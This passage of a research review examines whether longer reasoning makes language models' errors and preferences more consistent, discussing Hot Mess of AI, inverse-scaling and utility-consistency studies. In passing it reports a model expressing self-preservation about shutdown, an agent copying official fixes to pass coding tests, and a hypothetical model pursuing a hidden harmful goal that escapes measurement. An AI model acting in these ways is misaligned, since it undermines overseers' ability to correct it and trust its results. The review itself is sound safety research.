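or, in words, error = bias² + variance. Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much individual attempts differ from that average. This squared error is called the Brier score, and lower values are better.

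Hägele and colleagues applied the decomposition to repeated attempts by one trained model, whereas statisticians usually apply it to many models, each trained on slightly different data. They define error-incoherence as the total variance across a set of questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model always gives the same answer to each question, and 1 if its answers vary but their average is correct for every question.

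### A fixed wrong aim can look like noise

The table applies the Brier version to the question above.

| What the model does | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Guesses uniformly among the four options | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Picks A half the time and B half the time | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Picks A 99% of the time and B 1% of the time | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.0198 | 0.99 |

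The model in the third row makes only one kind of mistake, but its error-incoherence is the same as that of a model guessing at random. The measure therefore can't distinguish noise from a fixed wrong aim that the model pursues only some of the time. The rarer the wrong aim, the more it looks like noise. If a model picks the wrong answer B in a share e of attempts and is right in the rest, its error-incoherence is 1 − e. If the same number of mistakes is spread evenly over B, C and D, it is 1 − 2e/3. For e = 0.01, both are 0.99 to two decimal places.

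Hägele and colleagues used a logarithmic version for their main charts of multiple-choice results. In this version, the error of an attempt is −log of the probability it gives to the right answer, and a geometric mean replaces the ordinary average. They report that all versions give qualitatively similar results. But the logarithmic version has the same problem when a model puts all its probability on one option in each attempt. With the small constant that the paper adds to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, the model with one recurring mistake (third row) scores about 0.95, which makes it look slightly more scattered than the random guesser, at about 0.93.

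Asking for probabilities instead of a single choice affects the measured error-incoherence. A model that gives each option 25% on every attempt has no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0, even though it has no preferred wrong answer. Hägele and colleagues asked the frontier models for probabilities in their main tests so that the models could express uncertainty without switching answers. They found the same trends with the ordinary single-choice format.

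### How Hägele and colleagues ran the tests

The experiments covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all current reasoning models in the summer of 2025, with at least 30 attempts per question. On the science questions of GPQA and the general-knowledge questions of MMLU, the 30 attempts were split evenly among ten prompts, each with a different set of example questions. Error-incoherence on these tests therefore reflects sensitivity to the examples as well as random sampling. The MMLU tests used 100 questions from each subject, 5,700 in all.

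On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, the researchers ran each agent 30 times per task. They recorded which unit tests the agent's code passed and measured the squared distance between these results and passing every test. If a task has two tests, an agent that always passes only the first has bias but no variance, while an agent that sometimes passes only the first and sometimes only the second has both. An agent that cheats by copying the official fix from the project's history, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in other tests, can pass every unit test and so may have no measured error.

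The researchers also used questions about AI risk, such as whether the model would accept being shut down or having its goals changed. In one format, the model chose from given answers, one of which the question writers had labelled safe. In the other, it answered freely, and a separate program turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The free-answer questions had no single right answer to measure bias against, so for these they reported only how much the numbers varied.

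### Longer reasoning and more varied mistakes

Hägele and colleagues first sorted the questions by a model's average reasoning length and divided them into equal groups. Error-incoherence rose with reasoning length on GPQA, the coding tasks and the multiple-choice safety questions. On the coding tasks, o3-mini started with the lowest error-incoherence and had the steepest rise, while o4-mini started higher and rose less steeply. On the free-response questions, answers varied more when the reasoning was longer, with a few exceptions. Hägele and colleagues show the size of these effects only in charts.

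Harder questions can explain this result, because models reason longer about them and get more of them wrong. A model might always get nine of ten easy questions right and always get the tenth wrong because of a misconception, which gives an error-incoherence of 0. On each of ten hard questions, it might pick the right answer half the time and one particular wrong answer the other half. Its error-incoherence would then be 0.5, although its aims have not changed. On GPQA, bias and variance both rose with reasoning length, but variance rose faster. Hägele and colleagues agree that length partly measures difficulty. It reflects difficulty for models more than for people, since the length of a model's reasoning matched the length of other models' reasoning better than it matched GPQA's human difficulty ratings.

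To hold difficulty constant, they then split the attempts at each question by that question's median length. For the coding tasks, they used the number of actions instead. The longer attempts had substantially higher error-incoherence on GPQA and on the coding tasks, while accuracy was similar in both halves.

Two groups of attempts can be equally accurate but differ in error-incoherence. Suppose a model is right in 60% of its short attempts and 60% of its long ones. If the wrong short attempts all answer B, their error-incoherence is 0.60. If the wrong long attempts are split evenly among B, C and D, theirs is 0.73. The short and long halves each contain only about 15 attempts, so the Brier version underestimates the variance by about 7%, equally in both halves.

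This comparison is better than the first, but it doesn't show that reasoning longer causes more scattered errors. Many questions may have one tempting wrong answer that a short argument can support, and several others that only a long argument can reach. A physics student who forgets a factor of two in a one-line solution will get the same wrong result each time, while a ten-line solution has ten places to go wrong, leading to different results. If many questions are like this, any solver, model or person, would show more scattered errors in its longer solutions.

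The model may also reason longer because it is already unsure. Hesitating between answers, as gpt-oss-20b does in its longer chains, could both lengthen an attempt and make its outcome less predictable. Nobody assigned the attempts to be long or short, so the median split cannot separate these causes.

### Larger thinking budgets and averaged answers

Hägele and colleagues directly increased the amount of reasoning by raising the thinking budget on GPQA. They used low, medium and high settings for OpenAI's models, and about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens for Sonnet 4. Larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. The reduction was much smaller than the difference in error-incoherence between naturally short and naturally long attempts.

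Of the results in *The Hot Mess of AI*, this one is the most relevant to whether deeper search makes a model more coherent, because the model and the questions stay the same. Telling a model to think more made its errors, if anything, slightly less scattered, as the argument for deeper search predicts. The paper's headline finding, that models become more incoherent the longer they reason, describes which questions and attempts have scattered errors, not the effect of telling a model to think more.

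Even the small reduction could occur without the model's aims becoming steadier. Suppose a model always gets one question wrong in the same way, and on each of four others gives the right answer half the time and the same wrong answer the other half. Its error-incoherence in the Brier version is 2/6, or 0.33. If a larger reasoning budget lets it solve two of those four every time but doesn't correct the consistent error, the figure falls to 1/4, or 0.25.

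Hägele and colleagues suggest that larger budgets help because the model backtracks and corrects more of its errors. To test this, they counted how often the word "wait" appeared in Qwen3's reasoning, relative to its length. On GPQA, its frequency had no clear relation to error-incoherence, and on MMLU, errors tended to be more scattered when the word was more frequent. This check neither supports the explanation nor rules it out, because the word is a crude sign of self-correction and the model may use it more on harder questions.

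Averaging several attempts reduced scatter much more reliably. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. If the attempts are independent, averaging E of them divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged, and the measured variance followed this rule. For the model that alternates between A and B, averaging 32 attempts reduces the variance from 0.5 to about 0.016 and the error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.03. The averaged answer is much steadier, but it is still about halfway between A and B.

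This remedy doesn't suit an agent's irreversible actions, since a company can't send a customer 32 emails and then average them. Hägele and colleagues also argue that variance usually builds up over a series of actions unless something corrects it. This may be one reason longer runs of the coding agents ended less consistently.

### Model size

Model size had mixed effects on how scattered errors were. Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU, grouping the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Their error-incoherence was lower on the easiest questions but level or higher on the hardest, though this last trend was noisy. Gemma 3 and Llama 3, two families without built-in long reasoning, gave broadly similar results on MMLU, except that Llama 3's error-incoherence did not trend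 upward on the hardest questions.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an essay, objects to how the paper's abstract presents these results. The abstract stresses that larger models were more incoherent in several settings, but the essay says coherence stayed level or improved with size in most of the experiments. In Gemma 3, for example, error-incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the conclusion depends on how one weighs the experiments, since two of the three settings in the paper's summary of model size show a clear increase in incoherence.

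Those two settings are the 2023 survey and a synthetic experiment. The survey measured people's opinions of AI models, so it provides little evidence about the models' errors. In the synthetic experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. They trained each network on many examples of a position and the program's next step, then had it take 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting positions.

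Larger networks came closer to the lowest point, but bias shrank faster than variance as the networks grew. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective before they could pursue it reliably. The networks always took their most probable step, so their variance came from different starting positions, whereas in the tests of language models it came from repeated attempts at one task. Some of the smaller networks got stuck partway, which kept their variance low.

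According to the essay, the small networks missed the target because they lacked the ability to reach it, not because they were inclined toward another one. This is a fair objection to using the experiment as a model of AI systems with wrong goals. A child who always writes 7 × 8 = 54 makes a consistent error without aiming for 54. In all these tests, bias may come from ignorance, a misconception or a wrong aim, and the decomposition doesn't distinguish between them.

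The results on language models suggest that making a model larger does not reliably make its remaining errors more consistent. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did on both GPQA and MMLU.

### The dispute over the word "incoherence"

The critical essay mainly objects to the use of the word "incoherent". In ordinary use, an incoherent agent undermines its own efforts or has no settled purpose. The original version of *The Hot Mess of AI* defined a model's incoherence as the share of its error that came from variance. Under this definition, a broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent, and a model that almost never fails can be highly incoherent because its few failures vary. The essay questions whether this kind of incoherence is a reason to expect the second model not to pursue harmful goals.

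In the comments, one of the paper's researchers agreed that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The researcher listed two other kinds of coherence that the paper did not study: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single attempt are related. An agent could single-mindedly pursue one wrong aim in each attempt and still look incoherent by the paper's measure because it chose a different aim each time.

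Hägele and colleagues then revised *The Hot Mess of AI* and its accompanying blog post. The abstract in the conference listing still uses "incoherence", while a later version of the paper uses "error-incoherence". A heading in the original post claimed that scale doesn't imply "supercoherence", meaning more coherent behaviour than any human or institution shows. The revised post says only that scale doesn't imply that errors will be more coherent. It still presents the results as a piece of evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of goals nobody trained for.

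Sohl-Dickstein defended this broader interpretation. He accepted that a broken model with one fixed answer counts as coherent. But he argued that a powerful model with low bias and much higher variance would be safer, because any wrong goal it pursued would be less likely to stay the same across copies and over time. He also denied that the paper ignores AI systems that deceive people to protect a hidden goal. Such a system would consistently achieve an outcome people don't want, so its failures would appear as bias.

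The worked example shows why this defence is incomplete. A model that pursues a harmful goal in 1% of its attempts and behaves well in the rest has an error-incoherence of 0.99, even though the goal is the same each time. Sohl-Dickstein's point holds for a system that pursues its hidden goal every time it gets a particular task, because repeated attempts at that task would all fail in the same way. A system that behaves well in every test would produce no errors to decompose.

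The two sides also disagree about whether coherence is hard to train. Hägele and colleagues describe a language model as a dynamical system, one whose state evolves step by step, and say that systems that optimise a fixed objective make up a vanishingly small fraction of all such systems. The essay answers that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, which training produces easily. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this example supports his argument, because developers have to work for every property they want. AI companies do work hard to make agents reliable on long tasks, but he thinks they are reducing the total error without putting meaningful pressure on how it divides into bias and variance.

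That leaves open whether bias or variance will shrink faster, which depends on what training rewards. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts: the model missing its training objective, and the objective itself differing from what developers wanted. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, where the targets were right answers and passing tests. They worry that it would come to dominate as models become more capable if the objective is badly specified. An agent that learned to exploit a faulty reward in every attempt would have a large bias and hardly any variance.

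### When more reasoning lowers accuracy

Extra reasoning may still be worthwhile if a model's errors become more scattered but it gets more questions right. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks where more reasoning lowers accuracy. In one task, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2. One version adds irrelevant statements about probabilities, and another adds irrelevant Python code. Each version had 2,500 questions, with one to five of these distractors per question.

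Gema and colleagues varied the length of reasoning in two ways. First, they set a reasoning budget, using either a token limit with instructions such as "think harder" or the built-in reasoning levels of OpenAI's models. Second, they let each model choose its own reasoning length, collected five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest. The table shows how accuracy changed with longer reasoning.

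| Task and model | With larger set budgets | From shortest to longest natural attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Counting with mathematical distractors, Claude Opus 4 | Fell from nearly 100% to about 85–90% | Fell by a similar amount |
| Counting with mathematical distractors, DeepSeek-R1 | Little change | Fell from 70% to 30% with five distractors |
| Counting with Python distractors, Claude Opus 4 | Fell from nearly 100% to about 80% | Fell less |
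| Counting with Python distractors, o3 | Rose | Rose with one distractor, no clear trend with more |
| Logic puzzles with many linked clues, o3-mini | Rose | Fell |

The fall for Opus 4 under set budgets is good evidence that extra reasoning can cause errors. R1's much larger fall is weaker evidence because it appeared only when the model chose how long to reason, and R1 may have reasoned longest in attempts that were already going wrong. On the logic puzzles, o3-mini's longer attempts were less accurate even though a larger budget helped, so comparing attempts by the length a model chose can give a misleading picture of what extra reasoning does.

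The reasoning text suggests how the extra thinking did harm. The models were first distracted by the irrelevant details, then considered the simple, correct answer, and finally returned to the details and got the question wrong. If the chain works as a search, the models found the right answer but misjudged it, and searching deeper gave them more chances to reject it. This interpretation assumes that the written reasoning reflects how the models reached their answers.

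OpenAI's models were better at ignoring distractors but sometimes mistook an easy question for a famous hard one. When Gema and colleagues worded the counting questions like well-known paradoxes and set reasoning budgets, o3 did better with more distractors. They suggest that the distractors made the paradox harder to recognise, so o3 focused on the actual question.

In a task on predicting students' grades, longer reasoning led some models to shift from sensible assumptions to plausible but irrelevant features of the data. A few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this. On standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning. Gema and colleagues designed their tasks to expose failures, so the results show that longer reasoning can hurt, but not how often it does in ordinary use. The results also don't establish whether the added errors were scattered, because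 accuracy can fall whether a model repeats one wrong answer or gives many different ones.

Gema and colleagues also used 15 sets of safety questions from the collection that Hägele and colleagues used. In their tests, Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more self-preservation when it reasoned longer. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues found that the same model switched between two answers in almost every attempt at one question about being disconnected, but they chose that question because its answers were among the most variable.

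A model's answers can shift toward self-preservation and become more variable at the same time. Suppose that in 10% of short attempts and 30% of long ones, a model picks the answer that favors staying switched on, and the safe answer is to accept being shut down. With two options, the variance in the Brier version rises from 0.18 to 0.42 and bias² rises from 0.02 to 0.18. A larger share of the error is then systematic, so error-incoherence falls from 0.9 to 0.7. These answers concern an imagined shutdown, and a model that writes that it would prefer to stay on may do nothing to prevent a real one.

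## Tests of consistent preferences and sustained goal pursuit

Researchers need a right answer to measure a model's errors, but many of an agent's choices don't have one, such as whether a quicker flight is worth another $80. Researchers can still test whether an agent's choices are consistent with each other, and whether the agent works toward the outcomes it ranks highly. A system can do well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

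### The axioms of expected utility

Expected utility theory sets four conditions, or axioms, on an agent's preferences:

- **Completeness:** for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as getting B for certain.
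- **Independence:** if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a 10% chance of A to a 10% chance of B when the other 90% is the same in both gambles.

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences meet all four conditions chooses as if it assigned each outcome a number, called its utility, and always took the gamble with the highest average utility. Breaking the conditions can cost an agent money. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it will pay a little to swap C for B, then B for A, then A for C, and end up holding C again after paying three times.

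A system can satisfy all four axioms without pursuing anything. A spreadsheet that multiplies each prize by its probability and marks the larger product satisfies them, but does nothing to obtain a prize. The theorem concerns choices between options that someone else provides, so it does not require the chooser to come up with options, act on them, or persist when obstacles arise. It also puts no limit on what counts as an outcome, so an agent that paces between two rooms all day maximises a utility function that gives a point for every crossing. Failing the axioms is therefore stronger evidence against a stable goal than passing them is for one.

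### Switching reasoning on

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) gave models from several families questionnaires that test each axiom, and measured the share of decisions that complied. Some questions stated a clear goal, while others allowed for personal preference and tested only whether the answers were consistent with each other. Models that reasoned before answering complied more often, across families and sizes. This comparison varies depth directly, but only between reasoning and no reasoning. Tak and colleagues leave varying the thinking budget to later work.

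They studied Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in more detail. In one task it chose between a sure amount S and a probability p of winning a prize G. The gamble's advantage in expected value is

ΔEV = pG − S

so a 10% chance of $100 beats a sure $5 by $5. Tak and colleagues then fitted the curve

P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + e^−(τΔEV + b))

where b is a general taste for gambling and τ is how sharply the choice responds to value. If b is 0 and the gamble is better by $5, a model with τ = 0.1 gambles 62% of the time, and one with τ = 2 practically always gambles. With reasoning on, Qwen3-4B's curve was close to a step at zero. It took the gamble when the expected value was higher and refused when it was lower, although nobody had told it to maximise its winnings. It also took stated probabilities almost at face value and gave losses little of the extra weight that people give them.

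A model can behave this way without a lasting preference for money. In its chain of thought, a reasoning model can multiply each gamble's probability by its prize and choose the gamble with the larger result. Anything that applies one formula to every gamble will satisfy the axioms, as the spreadsheet does. Qwen3-4B did worse on questions without such an obvious formula. It set a lower price when selling an object than when buying the same object. An agent that buys something for $10 and sells it for $8 loses $2 each time. Tak and colleagues saw similar results in other reasoning models, and suggest that training for helpfulness makes models name fair prices instead of self-serving ones. Qwen3-4B also asked for less compensation to wait longer for money, the reverse of ordinary impatience, though the larger Qwen3-8B asked for more.

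Tak and colleagues also induced emotions by describing them in the prompt or by adding an emotion vector to the model's activations. When the prompt called for fear, Qwen3-4B almost never gambled, even when the gamble was much better than the sure amount. When it called for anger, the model sometimes gambled at a loss. Changing the activations had smaller and more gradual effects. Both methods reduced compliance with the axioms only modestly. The model's choices under fear were still fairly consistent with each other, but not with its choices under anger.

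On many tasks, the induced emotion changed little beyond the style of the answer unless reasoning was on. In Tak and colleagues' illustration, a model calculates that the gamble has the higher expected value, then declines it because the user wants it to show fear. The detailed results come mostly from one small model, but they suggest that reasoning makes a model better at acting on whatever aim the prompt gives it. This is evidence against the premise that an agent's evaluator ranks outcomes the same way across prompts, even though reasoning improved consistency within each prompt.

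### Reasoning length and coherent probabilities

Maximising expected utility also takes consistent probabilities. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether models obey the law of total probability:

P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X | z)

In one of Potash's items, three news sources report on whether a textile plant will close. Given the sources' track records, one of them, a gazette, has a 0.258 probability of being careful. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall probability of closure must then be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate session, so the model could not adjust one answer to fit the others. He then compared the model's direct answer for the overall probability with the value calculated from its other answers.

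He measured the gap in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50%.

| Model | Average gap in log-odds | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 1,100 |

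The two most coherent models reasoned the least. But the models in the table differ in developer, training and effort setting, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Potash therefore also measured the correlation between reasoning length and the size of the gap within each model. Across different items, it ranged from −0.22 for GPT-6.1 Sol to +0.25 for Haiku. Difficulty could explain a positive correlation, as it could in the tests of error-incoherence. When he compared three wordings of the same question, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to +0.13, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero.

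Potash measured how long the models reasoned without assigning them different reasoning budgets, and rewording a question may change that length only slightly. His results are good evidence that long reasoning is not a sign of coherent beliefs, but weaker evidence about the effect of a larger budget. They are compatible with the gains that Tak and colleagues found, because all seven models were already reasoning, so the test could not detect a benefit from turning reasoning on.

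The gaps were small when the item stated every probability and the calculation was simple. They were largest when the model had to turn phrases such as "almost always correct" into numbers and combine several linked claims. Haiku's average gap on these items reached 0.80. Averaging repeated answers could reduce some of the incoherence, because part of it was noise. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but GLM's answers mostly scattered around a consistent value as the wording changed, while Gemini's contradicted one another in the same way under every wording, which asking again would not fix.

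### Whether a model has one ranking

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made the main case that models have stable values. They had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They put each pair in both orders and fitted a model in which an outcome's utility varies randomly around a mean μ with standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing x over y is then

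Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, this is 76%.

The fit improved as models became larger and more capable. For the largest models, the chance that three outcomes formed a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, fell below 1%, compared with 25% for coin flips. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Larger models were also less favourable to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed, although Mazeika and colleagues note that this does not show that models resist having their preferences changed.

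These comparisons vary model size and ability but not depth of reasoning. Under the main prompt, the model had to reply with only "A" or "B", which left no room for reasoning in the answer.

An agent can rank outcomes consistently and still abandon a plan. When Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between $1,000 now and other sums later, its choices fit a hyperbolic curve well. On this curve, an amount A that arrives after t months is worth A/(1 + kt). If k = 1, $150 in a month is worth $75, so the agent prefers $100 today. A year earlier, the $150 is 13 months away and worth $10.71, while the $100 is 12 months away and worth $7.69, so the agent prefers the $150. It would therefore plan to wait and then change its mind when the time came. Hyperbolic curves fit the choices of larger models better, so on this measure larger models did not plan more steadily. However, the questions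 were hypothetical and did not test whether a model would abandon a plan it had begun.

### Violations that noise does not explain

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) dispute that a model has a single ranking with some noise. They had seven open models compare every pair among 50 items on each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, whom a runaway car should hit, which city is larger, and which isotope has the longer half-life. They presented each pair in four wordings and in both orders.

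If choices came from one ranking with equal noise on every item, a model that usually picks A over B and B over C would pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Every combination of model and task violated this rule significantly, even when Chawla and colleagues looked at one wording and one order at a time. For example, gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

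Chawla and colleagues propose that the model draws on several rankings, each of which is transitive. If it uses the orders ABC, BCA and CAB equally often, it picks A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each. Its most frequent choices then form a cycle, even though no single ranking does. A mixture like this often predicted held-out choices better than one ranking did.

Their test does not fully refute Mazeika and colleagues, whose model allows more noise on some outcomes than on others. Suppose A and B have mean utilities of 1 and 0.5 with almost no noise, while C has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. The agent picks A over B nearly always but A over C only 58% of the time. The test counts this as a violation, although the agent has only one ranking. Unequal noise of this kind cannot produce a true cycle like the one with the athlete, so such a cycle is harder to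 dismiss.

The number of rankings in the mixture also varied widely. For Gemma 4 31B, it was one for the moral dilemmas and about three for the jokes. The numbers for the dilemmas were highest for DeepSeek-R1 14B (4.9) and gpt-oss-20b (3.9), both reasoning models, but these two differ from the other models in many ways besides reasoning. For OLMo 3 7B, the mixture had nearly five rankings for city populations. Because city populations are facts, those rankings probably reflect different guesses or cues, and some of the rankings for jokes and dilemmas may too. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture had only one ranking even though the choices violated the rule, so a mixture does not explain every violation.

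*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with reasoning switched off. The models judged which of two situations was morally worse, with each situation violating one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for people's physical well-being. The researchers tested all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in two orders of presentation, which gave 60 sets of 21 choices across the five models. They read the probability of each choice from the model's first token.

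| Test | Sets that passed, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| The more probable choices fit one ranking | 36 |
| Every choice follows one ranking with at least 90% probability | 8 |
| A mixture of rankings can produce the exact probabilities | 13 |

Choices made by coin flip would pass the loosest test only about once in 400 attempts, so 36 passes indicate a lot of structure. But that structure was fragile, since reversing the order of the two situations changed the ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, the reversal moved physical care from the most serious concern to the second least serious.

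The few passes for mixtures seem to contradict Chawla and colleagues, but the two tests ask for different things. For any three options, a mixture requires

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

Wasson and colleagues required a mixture of rankings to account for the choice probabilities exactly, while Chawla and colleagues asked only which description predicts choices better. Suppose a model chooses A over B with probability 0.95, B over C with probability 0.95, and A over C with probability 0.80. These probabilities fail the exact test because the first two minus the third equals 1.10, and a mixture of rankings cannot give more than 1. Yet the single ranking A, B, C describes the choices well.

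When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over severity and order, four of the five models appeared to share almost the same ranking, with physical care first and loyalty last. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, none of the individual sets of choices produced the averaged ranking. Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over order. Averaging over order removes a known bias, but an agent usually faces a choice once and in one order, so an averaged ranking can make its conduct look more predictable than it is. Wasson and colleagues leave open whether reasoning would make the rankings more stable.

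Changing the form of a question can also expose contradictions that repeated sampling does not remove. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had six models estimate what a described user would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Suppose a model estimates that the user would pay up to $400 for one flight and $300 for another, and both cost $250. The price of the better flight could then rise by $100 before the user stopped preferring it. If the model answers $40 when asked directly how much the price could rise, its answers contradict each other. Ford and colleagues found large, persistent contradictions, particularly between these two kinds of question. The models were judging someone else's preferences, so this is weak evidence about their own. But an agent that shops for a user has to make such judgements, and it may pursue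 a different aim depending on which kind of question its software uses.

### Whether models use the abilities they have

An agent can fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability or because it does not apply the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

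(actual result − random result) / (best result given the agent's abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means that the agent made full use of its abilities, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. Suppose an agent has to build the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, the agent's measured abilities should allow 17.25 cm, and it achieves 16.5 cm. It gained 1.5 cm over chance out of a possible 2.25 cm, so its score is 0.67. An agent with poor abilities can still score 1 if it uses them fully.

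In the experiments, each measurement of a block's height was noisy, with a standard deviation of 10% of the height. A single reading of a 9 cm block is typically off by about 0.9 cm, while the average of nine readings is off by about 0.3 cm. Everitt and colleagues first tested each model separately on individual skills, such as estimating heights, thinking of possible arrangements and building a specified arrangement. They then simulated how well the model would do on larger tasks if it used those skills fully.

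Most of the eight models fell short of using their full abilities, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. All eight took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro's output, for example, stated that it should probably measure each block several times, but it took only one reading of each and built a poor tower. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was the whole task, but no better than other models when it also had to choose the arrangement.

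The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four larger tasks, which suggests the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, but they remained well below what its abilities allowed. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to be brief and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block nine times. A low score may therefore come from competing aims rather than a lack of aims.

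Everitt and colleagues did not test whether deeper reasoning helps. They tried reasoning models but dropped them because the models often invented the environment's responses instead of waiting for them. The models they kept could write out some reasoning before each action, but the researchers did not vary how much.

### Plans before and after reasoning

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined tests of behaviour with probes of activations. They had gpt-oss-20b move toward a goal one step at a time, on grids of up to 15 by 15 squares, with the whole grid in view. The model chose good moves less often on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the model's success did not depend on a familiar layout.

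The model might move poorly because it misrepresents the grid, not because it is weakly committed to the goal. To test this, Arghal and colleagues trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations just before it began to reason. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Some of these matches may be due to chance, because two of the four possible moves are often right, but the result suggests that many mistakes come from an inaccurate representation of the grid.

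Arghal and colleagues also trained probes to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations just before or just after it reasoned. The best probe got the first move right 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% after. For sequences of five or more moves, the activations from before reasoning were more informative. The accuracy of the reconstructed grid also fell from about 75% before reasoning to 60% after. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the model's representation from the broad layout toward the immediate action.

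Reasoning could make an agent plan further ahead without making longer plans easier for the probes to read afterwards. The probes used activations at only three tokens, and after reasoning the plan may be in the chain of thought, where the model can look it up when it needs it. Longer plans were also hard to read both before and after reasoning. Before reasoning, the probe got all of the first five moves right in only 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would get all five right in 0.1% of cases, but a probe that detected only the direction of the goal could do better than that by predicting the same move several times. The finding is therefore weak evidence that reasoning shortens the model's plans. It is no evidence that a larger reasoning budget would do so, because Arghal and colleagues compared two moments in each run and did not vary how long the model reasoned.

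### Staying with a goal over a long task

Goal drift is a gradual departure from the assigned goal as a task goes on. Longer reasoning could plausibly reduce it, because the model can restate the goal before each action. It could also make drift worse by filling the context with the model's own text, which pushes the original instructions further back.

Everitt and colleagues tested some of the abilities an agent needs to resist drift. In one task, a tower collapsed whenever it reached a certain height, and the model could rebuild it or give up. Models with higher goal-directedness scores tended to rebuild more, apart from the Gemini models. In other tasks, the environment replaced one action in five with a random one and sometimes inserted an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. Despite these disruptions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash used nearly all of their measured ability when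 they knew the block heights in advance.

Arghal and colleagues found that an object resembling a goal could distract gpt-oss-20b from its assigned goal. The model succeeded every time when it needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal. When they removed the door and left the key, the model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were toward the key. Picking up keys usually helps in games, so the model may have been following an association from its training text. The distraction happened early in short tasks, so it doesn't show that the assigned goal fades with time.

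The tasks in both studies were too short to settle whether agents drift from their goals. Everitt and colleagues usually excluded runs that were unfinished after about 100 steps, which may have removed some in which the model lost track of its goal. The newest model in either study, gpt-oss-20b, is from 2025, and agents have since taken on much longer work. In the Hugging Face attack, agents pursued one aim for days, but they could read one another's messages and pass notes to successors, so their persistence did not depend on any single agent remembering its assignment.

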